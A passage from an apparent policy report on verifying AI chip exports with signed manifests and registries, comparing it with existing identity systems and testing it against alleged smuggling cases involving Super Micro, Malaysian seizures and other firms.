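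The registry could close most of this gap by signing a pass for each planned border crossing. When the exporter records the departure from Taiwan, the registry would issue one pass for Kuala Lumpur and one for the airport in Indonesia. Each pass would contain the manifest number and be valid only within a window of a day or two. A smuggler who used a copy of the manifest to ship chips through Penang would have no pass for Penang. A second shipment through Kuala Lumpur with copies of the manifest and the pass would show up in the airport's log, which the devices there can share over a local network.

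The pass would not reveal the theft of a signing key after the last update. If the revocation list is more than a few hours old, an officer could phone headquarters and read out the manifest number and the signer's name. If the phone is also down, the consignment should wait, since most cargo spends hours in the warehouse anyway.

The device stores its decisions and uploads them later. If the upload reveals a conflict after the aircraft has left, Malaysian customs can warn Indonesian customs, which has about two hours before the servers land in Jakarta. The Malaysian bill also lets officers recall an aircraft that has departed, but the warning would nearly always be enough.

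### What each country checks

Taiwan, the exporting country, is the best place to test the chips, because an auditor can run the tests at the factory before the builder seals the crates. Taiwanese customs then confirms that the crates at the airport are the ones the auditor saw, checks the number of chips against the licence and records the dispatch.

Malaysia mainly has to find out what has changed since then. It checks the seals, the route and the onward booking, tests one or two servers, and confirms that all 30 crates leave. Indonesia counts the crates again, checks both the original and the Malaysian seals, and confirms the arrival to the registry. It can leave most further chip tests to the data centre, where the operator has to switch the servers on anyway.

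If dummies entered the consignment before the Taiwanese check, the tests in all three countries can find them. With three dummies among the 30 servers and five random tests in each country, the chance of finding at least one is 82 percent. It would rise to 89 percent if the countries avoided testing the same server twice, but then a thief who learned which servers had already passed could replace those. The extra seven points are probably not worth that risk, so each country should draw its own sample from all 30. If the swap happens in the Kuala Lumpur warehouse after the inspection there, only the Indonesian tests can detect it.

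Malaysia is also a large importer, but its customs officers would have less information about imports. The permit rule does not cover them, and according to Teoh, Malaysian regulations do not make data centres disclose their end users. A manifest would give officers a name to check, but Malaysia would first have to require one on import. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) describes a government review of whether chips brought into or routed through the country had since left it, and whether the shipments were legal. Officials could answer much of the first question by searching a database of signed arrival and departure records.

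BIS issued the licence and may know things about the buyer that Malaysia doesn't, even though the United States is not on the route. But BIS may be slow to help. Teoh reports that Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from US counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. A hold that waits for BIS should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 48 hours, after which Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat decides on the evidence it has.

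### No manifest, no release

All of these checks start with a manifest, so the easiest way for a smuggler to avoid them is to send none. The scheme therefore needs a rule that customs holds any controlled AI chips that arrive without a valid manifest. The exporter would get a short period to supply one. If the exporter could not, customs would keep the goods in the warehouse and refer the case to investigators.

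Under this rule, a smuggler who declares AI servers must account for every chip in them. Smugglers can avoid this by declaring the servers as something else. Malaysian customs, for example, found servers declared as electric components. The software would not have run a signature check on that consignment, because its papers listed nothing that required a manifest. If officers recognised one disguised consignment in ten, the rule would stop one in ten, however good the cryptography was.

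Customs could make disguise riskier by adding a compulsory question to the declaration for every computer, computer part and integrated circuit, asking whether the consignment contains a controlled AI chip. An exporter who hid chips and answered no would have made a specific false statement, which is easier to prosecute than a vague description. Officers could then concentrate their X-ray checks on heavy consignments whose exporters answered no. The Malaysian bill would also help in the narrow case where items are found concealed on board an aircraft or vehicle. It treats any such items as strategic items, so the officer would not have to work out their TPP first.

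CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from its inspection programme while such purchases remained a small part of the market. At a border, the same exemption would let someone send 240 chips in 30 parcels of eight. A repair centre would need little work to produce a one-record manifest for a single replacement chip, so there is little reason to exempt small parcels.

Older hardware is a more difficult exception. A strict rule would stop second-hand A100 servers at the first border, because officers cannot test their chips' keys. An owner could take such a server to an approved auditor, who would photograph the boards and sign a manifest based on serial numbers. Customs could accept these manifests for A100s and other older chips, but should refuse them for newer chips such as the H100 or B200, because smugglers would otherwise use the exception for those too.

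## Comparable systems already in use

Besides electronic passports and nuclear inspectors' seals, several systems already in use include part of the chip passport scheme. The closest technically is from the computer industry, where manufacturers sign a list of a machine's parts so that the buyer can check the parts against it on delivery.

### Signed parts lists for computers

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security, publishes a format for platform certificates, which computer makers sign at the factory. Each certificate gives the machine's model and serial number and lists components such as processors, memory modules and drives. It also refers to the certificate of the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own secret key.

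When the machine arrives, the buyer's software makes four checks:

1. It checks the maker's signature on the platform certificate with a root key that it already holds.
2. It encrypts a random number with the TPM's public key. Only the TPM named in the certificate can decrypt it.
3. It asks the running machine for an inventory of its parts.
4. It compares the inventory with the signed list, line by line.

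| Part | In the signed certificate | From the delivered machine | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Reference to the TPM's own certificate | Answer to a fresh random challenge | The original TPM is present |
| Whole machine | Maker, model, serial number | Values stored in its firmware | The firmware holds the expected values |
| Memory module or drive | Maker, model, usually a serial number | Values that the part reports | The part reports the expected values |
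| Network card | Maker, model, hardware address | Values that the card reports | The card reports the expected values |

The TPM is the only component on the list that is verified using a secret it holds. The others are identified by electronic numbers, which are easy to rewrite. On many servers the TPM sits on a small plug-in board, so a thief could move it to a second machine and program that machine to report the expected inventory.

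This weakness matters less to an ordinary buyer than it would to customs. A bank that orders 100 servers trusts the company that sent them and mainly worries about tampering in transit. At a border, the sender may be a smuggler who has had weeks to alter what the server reports.

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), NIST guide SP 1800-34, demonstrates the method with equipment from Dell, HP, Intel and others. The maker creates the signed list, and the buyer checks it on delivery and again while the machine is in use. *The Root of Supply Chain Security*, by Eclypsium, a company that worked on the guide, quotes its definition of a device with integrity: it is "genuine and all changes to the device were authorized and expected". A legitimate repair is therefore not a fault, as long as someone has recorded it.

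Dell sells a similar check called Secured Component Verification. For servers, the factory stores a signed list of parts in the management controller, and a Dell program compares the list with the installed parts. It is unclear whether the list would identify each of the eight GPUs in an AI server.

The US National Security Agency also advises agencies with national security systems to test computers before accepting them, using TPMs and platform certificates, according to SoS-VO's summary, *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*. Nobody appears to have published how often these checks find tampering in real deliveries, or how often they raise false alarms. The false alarm rate would be especially useful to customs.

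A chip scheme could base the server builder's record almost directly on the platform certificate format. These certificates belong to the X.509 family, so builders already have tools that put parts lists into them. For repairs, the Trusted Computing Group defines a "delta" certificate, which lists only the parts added, changed or removed. The format also has an optional field that points to a component's own certificate. A builder could probably use this field to link each GPU to its device certificate, and the inspector could then test the GPU's key instead of trusting a reported serial number.

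### The EU's digital product passport

The European Union is building a system in which customs must look up a product before releasing it, whereas a platform certificate is used only between seller and buyer. The system uses digital product passports, which are electronic records of a product's materials, repair instructions or compliance with EU rules. Under the ecodesign regulation of the European Union (2024), a code on the product, its packaging or its papers leads to the passport. The company or a service provider stores the passport, and a central registry holds little more than identifiers and tariff codes.

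An importer will have to give customs the registration number that the registry issued for the product. The customs computer will then check that this number and the declared tariff code match the registry. Customs may release the goods for sale in the EU only if both match.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the regulation |
| 20 July 2026 | The registry opens, one day after the legal deadline |
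| 6 August 2026 | The detailed rules for the registry take effect |
| 18 February 2027 | First deadline for companies, covering certain large batteries |
| 6 August 2030 | Latest date for the automatic link to customs systems |

In December 2026 the EU's Digital Product Passport registry is open, but customs offices do not yet have to make the automatic check. The European Commission launched the registry together with a testing environment, according to the EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026). EU4Armenia's *EU’s Digital Product Passport Registry goes live* describes the current period as a testing phase, and there are no results yet by which to judge the registry.

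CDX's *EU Digital Product Passport* reports that six technical standards were ready around the time of the launch, but the security standards, on access rights and data authentication, were still drafts. A battery passport can perhaps launch without these standards, but a chip registry could not, because it would record sensitive locations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and allows only verified companies to register a passport. A company usually proves its identity with an electronic seal from an approved provider, and the verification lasts at most three years. This would keep out people who impersonate another company, but a newly founded shell company can still obtain a seal.

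When a company registers a passport, the Commission's software checks the passport's structure, its scope (a model, a batch or a single item) and whether the tariff code is plausible for that type of product. It does not check whether the contents are true, which remains the job of national market inspectors. The company can then download a sealed proof of registration containing the product identifier, a time stamp and a hash of the passport. An officer could in principle verify this proof offline, much like a signed manifest.

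The customs check compares the registration number and tariff code on a shipment's papers with those in the registry. If a trader copies a genuine battery's registration number onto the papers for 1,000 fakes and enters the right tariff code, the software finds a match. When a passport covers a whole model, many honest shipments use the same number, so a repeat is not suspicious. A chip scheme would need item-level records and a rule that the registry look for repeated numbers, neither of which is part of the minimum check in the EU regulation.

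The EU's customs check of digital product passports applies only to goods that someone wants to release onto the EU market. Servers that only change planes in Frankfurt would not go through it, although a diversion check on AI chips would be most useful during transshipment. Passport rules currently cover products including batteries, toys, detergents and construction products, but not AI chips.

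Two of the EU's choices deserve copying. First, neither registration nor release by customs counts as proof that a product complies with the law, so an importer cannot later use the automatic check as a defence. A chip exporter should likewise remain liable for a false manifest after customs has accepted it. Second, a new passport for a product that already has one must link to the old passport, much as a split manifest would refer to the original.

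The rules are weaker on breakdowns. The Commission may suspend the registry without notice during a cyber-attack, but the implementing regulation appears to contain no fallback for goods waiting at a border. The helpdesk is open from 08:00 to 20:00 Brussels time, but cargo aircraft often land at night. If the customs link takes until its deadline, it will arrive six years after the law, even though EU members already share customs rules. A chip scheme between Taiwan, Malaysia, Indonesia and the United States would start with less in common, although it would cover far fewer products and companies.

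### US trials of signed import data

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has spent several years testing Verifiable Credentials, the signed digital documents that UN/CEFACT is adopting for trade papers. The first tests, in 2023, covered steel and pipeline oil. International Trade Today's *CBP Completes First Interoperability Standards Test* (2023) reports that 23 companies participated. Six Mexican steelmakers took part in a related pilot, according to a press release from the software supplier and a steel association, *CANACERO and Transmute Successfully Conclude Pilot Demonstrating Use of Verifiable Credentials* (Silicon UK).

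The steel test followed the metal from manufacturer to import, partly to check its origin under the North American trade agreement. ST&R's *CBP Testing Interoperability in Preparation for ACE 2.0* reports CBP's view that the tests removed the need for paper documents and let companies and officials exchange data in real time. John (2024), an official at the Department of Homeland Security, circulated an announcement that called the tests a technological success. These judgements all come from organisations that ran or supplied the tests, and none gives an error rate or mentions a false document that the system caught.

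A second round in 2024 was to cover e-commerce, food safety and natural gas, and three data exchanges with foreign customs services were planned for 2025. HSToday's *Partner Government Agencies and Businesses Join CBP to Demonstrate Global Interoperability Standards* describes later demonstrations in which software verified credentials automatically. The results of the foreign exchanges would be useful here, because a chip manifest has to work between countries, but they do not appear to be public.

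According to John, CBP chose one signature format for the 2024 tests but expected to accept a second in regular use because trading companies had already adopted that one. The standard CBP chose also covers COSE, the compact format that would suit a printed chip manifest. Customs services that wait too long to settle on a format may likewise have to maintain several.

A CBP notice about crude oil (2026) gives the most detailed account of a trial. Oil moves through a pipeline at about two miles an hour, so a batch of 60,000 barrels can take weeks to arrive and may change owners several times on the way. CBP staff currently check importers' declarations by hand against monthly reports from pipeline operators, and the reports have no standard format.

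In the new test, which began on 2 July 2026 and runs for a year, importers and operators upload their documents to a platform built by Neoflow. The platform turns the data into credentials and sends them to CBP in near real time. The importer and the operator both upload the ticket for a completed delivery, so each provides a check on the other. CBP then compares this data with the usual filings, which companies must still submit.

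However, if an owner sells a batch in transit to a company outside the test, CBP may receive no more test data about it. A chip registry would have the same gap. Signed records suit chips with fused keys much better than oil, because companies mix oil from different sources and no barrel has its own identity.

CBP does not intend to penalise companies solely for discrepancies in the test data. The same rule would be sensible for the first year of a chip manifest. A voluntary trial can show whether the software works and what it costs, but not how smugglers would respond, because it attracts companies with little to hide.

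CBP may go further. In its September 2026 notice, *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility*, it asked companies which technologies can attach tamper-proof credentials to the movement of goods and what weaknesses those technologies have. It also asked how an importer could prove that a foreign export document is identical to the one the exporter gave its own customs service. A digital signature from that customs service would prove this directly. The documents CBP may collect include export licences for dual-use goods. Comments were due by 1 December 2026, and CBP has not yet proposed a rule.

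### Phones, cars and guns

Governments have much longer experience with identity numbers that contain no secret. Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI. The first eight digits identify the model, the next six identify the individual phone, and the last is a check digit that anyone can calculate. The phone sends the number to the network when it connects.

Several countries use registration of phones' unique ID numbers (IMEIs) to enforce import rules. India requires importers to register each phone's IMEI on a government portal before the phone enters the country. Pakistan's networks block unregistered phones, and owners pay any import duty when they register. In Turkey, a phone bought abroad stops working on local networks after 120 days unless its owner registers it and pays a fee.

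The scheme gives ordinary buyers a strong reason to comply, since a blocked phone loses much of its value. It has also created a market in copied numbers. Some repair shops in Pakistan and Turkey overwrite the IMEI of an untaxed phone with one from a registered phone. In 2020, police in Meerut, India, reported that more than 13,000 phones were using the same IMEI. The networks had carried calls from these phones despite the duplication. So many duplicates suggest a fault or fraud in production or repair rather than tampering by individual owners.

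A phone network can detect when one identity number appears in two cities at once, or when a number assigned to a cheap model is used by an expensive one. But the number alone doesn't show which phone is genuine, so an honest owner may lose service because someone else copied their number. A registry of AI chips based on printed or electronic serial numbers would have the same problem, with a stronger incentive to cheat, because a single chip can cost more than 50 phones. If each chip has a fused key, a customs officer can test which of two chips with the same serial number is genuine.

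Phones also have to contact a public network to be useful, so the authorities can check the number every day. An AI chip can work for years in a closed data centre, so the border may be one of the few places where an official ever sees it, unless the owner also has to answer location checks.

The US rules for used vehicles rely more on physical inspection. Anyone who exports a used car by sea or air must present the car and its ownership papers to customs at least 72 hours before departure. An officer can check the 17-character vehicle identification number on the car against the papers and records of stolen vehicles. Car makers put the number in several places, some hard to reach, so a thief who changes only the plate on the dashboard risks discovery.

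Thieves get round this in two ways. Some copy the number of a similar, legally owned car onto a stolen one. Others load the car into a shipping container and declare it as furniture or spare parts, so no officer sees the number. The second method corresponds to declaring AI servers as electrical components. Decades of experience with cars suggest that identity numbers do little to stop it, and that only inspecting suspicious containers works.

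The 72-hour rule would be useful for AI servers because it would give customs in Taiwan time to test every chip rather than a sample. Testing all 30 servers in the example takes 30 to 45 hours at one bench. The equipment, worth $12 million, would need three days of secure storage, and air freight customers pay to avoid that kind of delay. The delay might be reasonable for a first shipment from an unknown exporter.

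CBP's *Automated Commercial Environment (ACE) Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo Test* (2026) renewed a trial of electronic export manifests for ships. PRIA's *CBP Renews 2015 Electronic Shipping Test for Two More Years* lists the identification number of used vehicles among the manifest's data fields and reports that CBP proposed new regulations in February 2026 as a result of the test. A field for a chip manifest number would be a similar addition, though most AI servers travel by air.

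BIS, which has licensed exports of most ordinary firearms since 2020, already requires exporters to keep a record of each gun's serial number, make, model and calibre. Exporters must also include these details in the export filing for some shipments, mainly temporary ones. For most exports, BIS does not require companies to keep the serial numbers of AI chips, which are worth many times as much as a $500 pistol.

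Gun serial numbers are mainly used after a crime. Police who recover a pistol abroad can ask US authorities to trace it to its first buyer. Criminals grind the number off to prevent this, although a laboratory can sometimes recover it by treating the metal with acid. A chip record would similarly help investigators trace a diverted server found in a raid. To hide the server's origin, someone would have to disable the fused key in all eight chips without breaking them, which is considerably harder than grinding off a number.

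### Laboratory tests for chips bound for China

US rules already require a powered test for one group of AI chips before export. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case licences to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is also under both but closer to them, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

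Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips match the licence application:

1. The exporter names a laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee.
2. The laboratory chooses a representative sample from the batch. It need not test every chip.
3. It checks, on US soil, that the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of the links to other chips are at or below the figures in the application.
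4. It gives the exporter a certificate, which the exporter sends to BIS before the goods leave.

The location requirement means an exporter has to bring chips made in Taiwan to the United States before shipping them to China, because shipments to China from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, which is an important safeguard because the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory.

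The test checks only whether the chips are more powerful than the exporter says. BIS announced that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance figures for the laboratory to confirm. It does not require serial numbers, public keys or a seal on the tested boxes. An exporter could have 1,000 H200s tested and send 1,000 different chips with the certificate, and nothing in the document would reveal the swap.

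The rule leaves the method of testing performance to the laboratory. TPP is a theoretical peak, so a laboratory that timed a real calculation would probably get a figure below the limit even if the chip's TPP were somewhat above it. To calculate the true TPP, the laboratory would have to establish the number of active processing units and their maximum clock speed.

It also sets no sample size. A small sample may be enough to check performance, because chips of one model are nearly identical, but it is much weaker for checking identity, because every chip has its own key. If ten chips in a shipment of 1,000 were not on the list, a laboratory that tested 30 at random would have only about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

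There is little evidence on how the testing works in practice, partly because exports began slowly. On 14 July 2026, six months after the rule took effect, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, quotes him saying that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

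The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, came the next month. By then, China had introduced its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US-licensed allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. To check that condition, an inspector would need a list of which chips belong in which country, because a performance certificate doesn't show where a chip is allowed to be.

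No laboratory, exporter or agency appears to have published how many chips the laboratories tested, how long the tests took or whether any shipment failed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter as saying that Kessler had pushed staff to speed up licence approvals. If laboratories face similar pressure from the exporters who pay them, published sample sizes and failure rates would be a useful check.

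An identity test would add little work to this procedure, because the laboratory already has the chips under power, with suitable cooling and trained staff. It could run a challenge-response test on each sampled chip, seal the crates and sign the result. Testing all 100,000 chips in one company's allowance would take 12,500 to 18,750 bench hours, at the 60 to 90 minutes per eight-chip server estimated for a customs bench. That is about two to three weeks on 40 benches running day and night, though a laboratory with automated equipment could presumably work faster.

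## Known smuggling cases tested against the scheme

Smuggling cases that have come to light since 2025 give a rough test of the scheme because they show where smugglers allegedly lied. Some gave a false name for the buyer, and others gave a false description of the goods. In one case, inspectors saw replicas after the real servers had gone. Most of the details come from indictments and customs statements, so they are allegations not yet tested in court. Only two of the defendants named here, Ting-Wei Sun and Alan Hao Hsu, appear to have pleaded guilty.

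### Super Micro: real servers and a false buyer

The largest case involves Super Micro, the California server builder. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, shipped to Super Micro's site in Taiwan, and then sent to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they left for China.

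Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China this way from late April to mid-May 2025 alone. At $400,000 each, that would be about 1,275 servers with 10,200 chips, or more than 40 times the example consignment.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export controls, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current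 senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a replacement indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced. Shao, a Chinese national, allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the US government blacklisted in November. Prosecutors told reporters that one of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

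If the servers had travelled with signed manifests, the delivery to Company-1 would have passed every check. The crates held real servers, so the seals would have been intact and the chips would have returned correct responses. The goods also followed the route on the waybill. The only false entry would have been the end user, which the officer at the airport could check only against the licence. There may have been no licence, because the sale probably did not need one at the time if Company-1 was in one of the five countries that BIS added to its rules in November 2026.

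A licensing officer could have exposed the false end user without any cryptography. At $400,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers. If they all held eight B200s, the GPUs alone could draw up to 50 megawatts, so Company-1 would have needed a very large data centre or several smaller ones. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the indictment alleges that Chang helped to produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough capacity. An official can ask the electricity company about a 50-megawatt power connection, which is much harder to fake than a lease.

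The "no manifest, no release" rule should apply to the second leg, in unmarked boxes, but it would have helped only if officers had recognised what was inside.

A registry would have given the authorities another chance. It would have listed the chips as held by Company-1, with no record of a later departure. If the rules had also required chips to respond from the buyer's data centre within 30 days of arrival, responses from those delivered between late April and mid-May would have been due by mid-June. Company-1 could have said that the servers were still in a warehouse, as it allegedly told Super Micro's auditors. The scheme therefore needs a limit on how long a buyer may store controlled chips without switching them on, or a way to test them in storage.

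The allegations against Shao support the same conclusion. After Super Micro suspended business with Megaspeed over compliance concerns in February 2025, he and others allegedly supplied false addresses for servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* (2026). A name check would have missed orders placed through a front company. An address is easier to test, because a regulator can send a request to the chips supposedly located there and measure the delay before they respond.

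### The dummy servers

A chip test would have worked best in the warehouse. When Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed the team thousands of dummy servers. Prosecutors say some of the same dummies reappeared in December for a check by the US Department of Commerce. Before that visit, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers onto them.

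Those stickers would have matched an inspector's list, but the machines didn't work, so an inspector could have exposed these replicas by trying to start one. Cryptography would matter against a better replica, such as a cheap server with old GPUs and altered software that reports the right model and serial numbers. Such a server would start normally but fail the challenge-response test.

The inspector would have to choose which machines to test. If the host chose, one real server would be enough to pass. Even if one machine in ten were real, three random tests would miss the fraud only about once in 1,000 inspections.

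A warehouse is also a better place for the test than a transit airport, because inspectors don't have to finish before a flight leaves. But by August the servers from the spring deliveries had been gone for about three months, so a failed test could not have brought them back. It could still have stopped later sales to Company-1 and given investigators an earlier start.

### Insiders who can sign or audit

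The accused in this case include people at Super Micro, the company that would have signed the manifests. Super Micro both builds and exports servers, so it would hold two of the signing keys in the layered arrangement. The smugglers wanted real chips to leave under an acceptable name, so a corrupt manager could have signed an accurate list of chips with a false end user.

Signed manifests would still have given prosecutors clearer evidence than the encrypted messages and company records they must now use to reconstruct each shipment. It is hard to say whether the prospect of such evidence would have deterred anyone, because the accused allegedly took large risks anyway.

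The indictment also alleges that the company's compliance team put holds on shipments as Company-1's purchases grew, and that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove them. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. A sales executive would find it harder to lift a hold in a government registry, provided the agency, not the exporter, decides when to release it. This is a reason to register audit results as well as shipments.

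A bribed auditor is a harder problem, because the scheme relies on auditors to test servers at the factory. BIS could generate the random number in Washington and check the answers there, so the auditor could not simply invent a pass. However, the auditor could let a replica relay the number to the real server in China, so BIS would also have to measure how long the answers take. For expensive consignments, sending two auditors from different firms, chosen at short notice, would also be sensible.

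### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free zone of the country's main airport. Their papers listed them as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit stop, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October officers found 30 servers declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for another Asian country without the permit Malaysia requires.

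Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) reports that customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. AsiaOne adds that the five cases involved chips worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October seizures alone come to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other three cases probably involved few chips. Customs called in a Malaysian firm to assist with the investigation after each seizure. Customs has not named the October shipment's final destination, so China is only a plausible guess.

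Neither shipment would have come with a manifest, and the software checks would not have run. Officers found the servers through physical inspection, and customs does not appear to have explained why it chose those consignments. Finding 72 servers in a random inspection would suggest that many similar loads get through, but finding them on an informant's tip would be weak evidence of how many do. Officers may also find AI servers by chance when they open computer equipment to look for drugs. Five days after the June seizure, Malaysian customs found vape liquid laced with methamphetamine inside computer casings.

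The scheme could have helped after the seizures. Officers could have started one server, read its eight public keys and looked up in the registry who last held those chips. If the last holder was a distributor in another country, investigators would have known within hours where to begin. Without a registry, they have to ask the builder or the US authorities to look up serial numbers, which the smugglers may have changed.

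That would work only if the chips were in the registry and could pass an identity test. Customs valued the June servers at about 735,000 ringgit each, less than half the value of the October ones. The June servers may have been older or held fewer chips. If they contained A100s, officers would have had only serial numbers to check.

### Chips under a false brand

Hao Global, a company in Missouri City, Texas, was central to the $160 million "adapters" case. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that its owner, Hsu, bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Morrison Foerster noted that the network put a false brand on some of the chips.

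Relabeling a board does not change the key in its chip. An officer who tested one of these "adapters" would have received a response with an Nvidia certificate, strong evidence of a false declaration. But the officer would first need a reason to test an adapter. A training guide with photographs of common AI boards might therefore help officers catch false branding more than the chip's key would, since a heavy board with a large heat sink does not look much like an ordinary adapter.

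Hsu's purchases also reveal a gap in the scheme. A manifest describes a consignment that crosses a border, so a sale from North Carolina to Texas would not produce one. If the registry covered domestic sales, it would have listed Hao Global as holding a large number of controlled chips. The US attorney in the case called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". BIS could look for such cases before the chips reached an airport by comparing each holder's registered chips with the data-centre space it is known to own or rent.

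Companies would probably object to registering domestic sales, which need no export licence. The registry could reduce the burden by recording only the first few transfers of new chips, or only purchases above a certain number of chips. Smugglers could evade a quantity threshold by splitting their orders between several shell companies, so covering all transfers of new chips seems safer.

### False end users in the EarthMade and Tampa cases

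Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, was arrested on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he faces three counts over servers that went to China. He allegedly sent them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with paperwork naming acceptable end users and destinations. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that in one transaction he ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

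A signed manifest would have had the same weakness here as with Company-1. The chips were real, and the first flight went to the destination on its papers. If the whole $300 million moved in loads of that size, there would have been about 40 loads. Customs in Kuala Lumpur could have tested every chip in all 40 on arrival without finding anything wrong.

The payments looked much stranger than the goods. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. A shipping company normally moves servers for someone else and has no reason to pay for them. The manifest format described earlier has fields for the exporter, consignee and end user, but none for the payer. Adding one would take a few dozen bytes. A correct entry would have raised suspicion at once, and investigators could check a false one against bank records.

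A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer based in China. With a shared registry, the official could have recorded this as an unlicensed departure, and BIS would have seen it alongside EarthMade's other shipments. It is unclear how soon US authorities learned of the statement.

In the smaller Tampa case, prosecutors charged Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li and others in November 2025 in a case involving Janford Realtor, a Florida company. According to Dennis, the group exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million in transfers from China. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s.

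The A100s, like other older chips, would have needed an auditor's manifest, and the auditor might well have asked why a property company was exporting them. The H200s could have been given the test and would have passed, since nobody has suggested they were fake. In both shipments the best clue was the exporter, which ordinary risk scoring can flag.

In August 2025, US prosecutors brought similar charges against two Chinese nationals. They accused the pair of shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars from a company in El Monte, California, through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times.

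### The 917 servers in Singapore

Singapore's prosecutors have focused on how companies bought their servers. On 1 July 2026 they charged four companies with offences involving false representation, and the authorities seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Early investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a company director and the fifth person charged in the case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) puts the number of servers at 917.

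Investigators have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia AI chips. A manifest could settle this, because the builder's signed record for each server would list its GPUs and their keys. An investigator could look up all 917 servers in an afternoon. If each server held eight controlled chips, the case would involve 7,336 chips.

The manifest would have been less useful for preventing the alleged fraud. A seller who believes a false statement about the end user will put it in the manifest, and the signature will still be valid. The false name then appears in every later document, perhaps including the licence. Requiring the end user to sign the manifest as well would help if a smuggler had used a real company's name without its knowledge, but not if the end user was part of the fraud, as prosecutors say Company-1 was.

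### Resale and remote use after a lawful arrival

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware it had imported. The outcome is not yet known. If the imports were genuine, signed manifests would have passed inspection at import, and customs would have had another chance to check the chips only if they came back through an airport under an honest description.

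The import records would still help investigators. They would show exactly which chips should be at the subsidiary's sites, and powered tests on a random sample could show whether many were missing. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for data-centre inspections would work better with this list, because inspectors could check a chip's key against a record the operator did not write.

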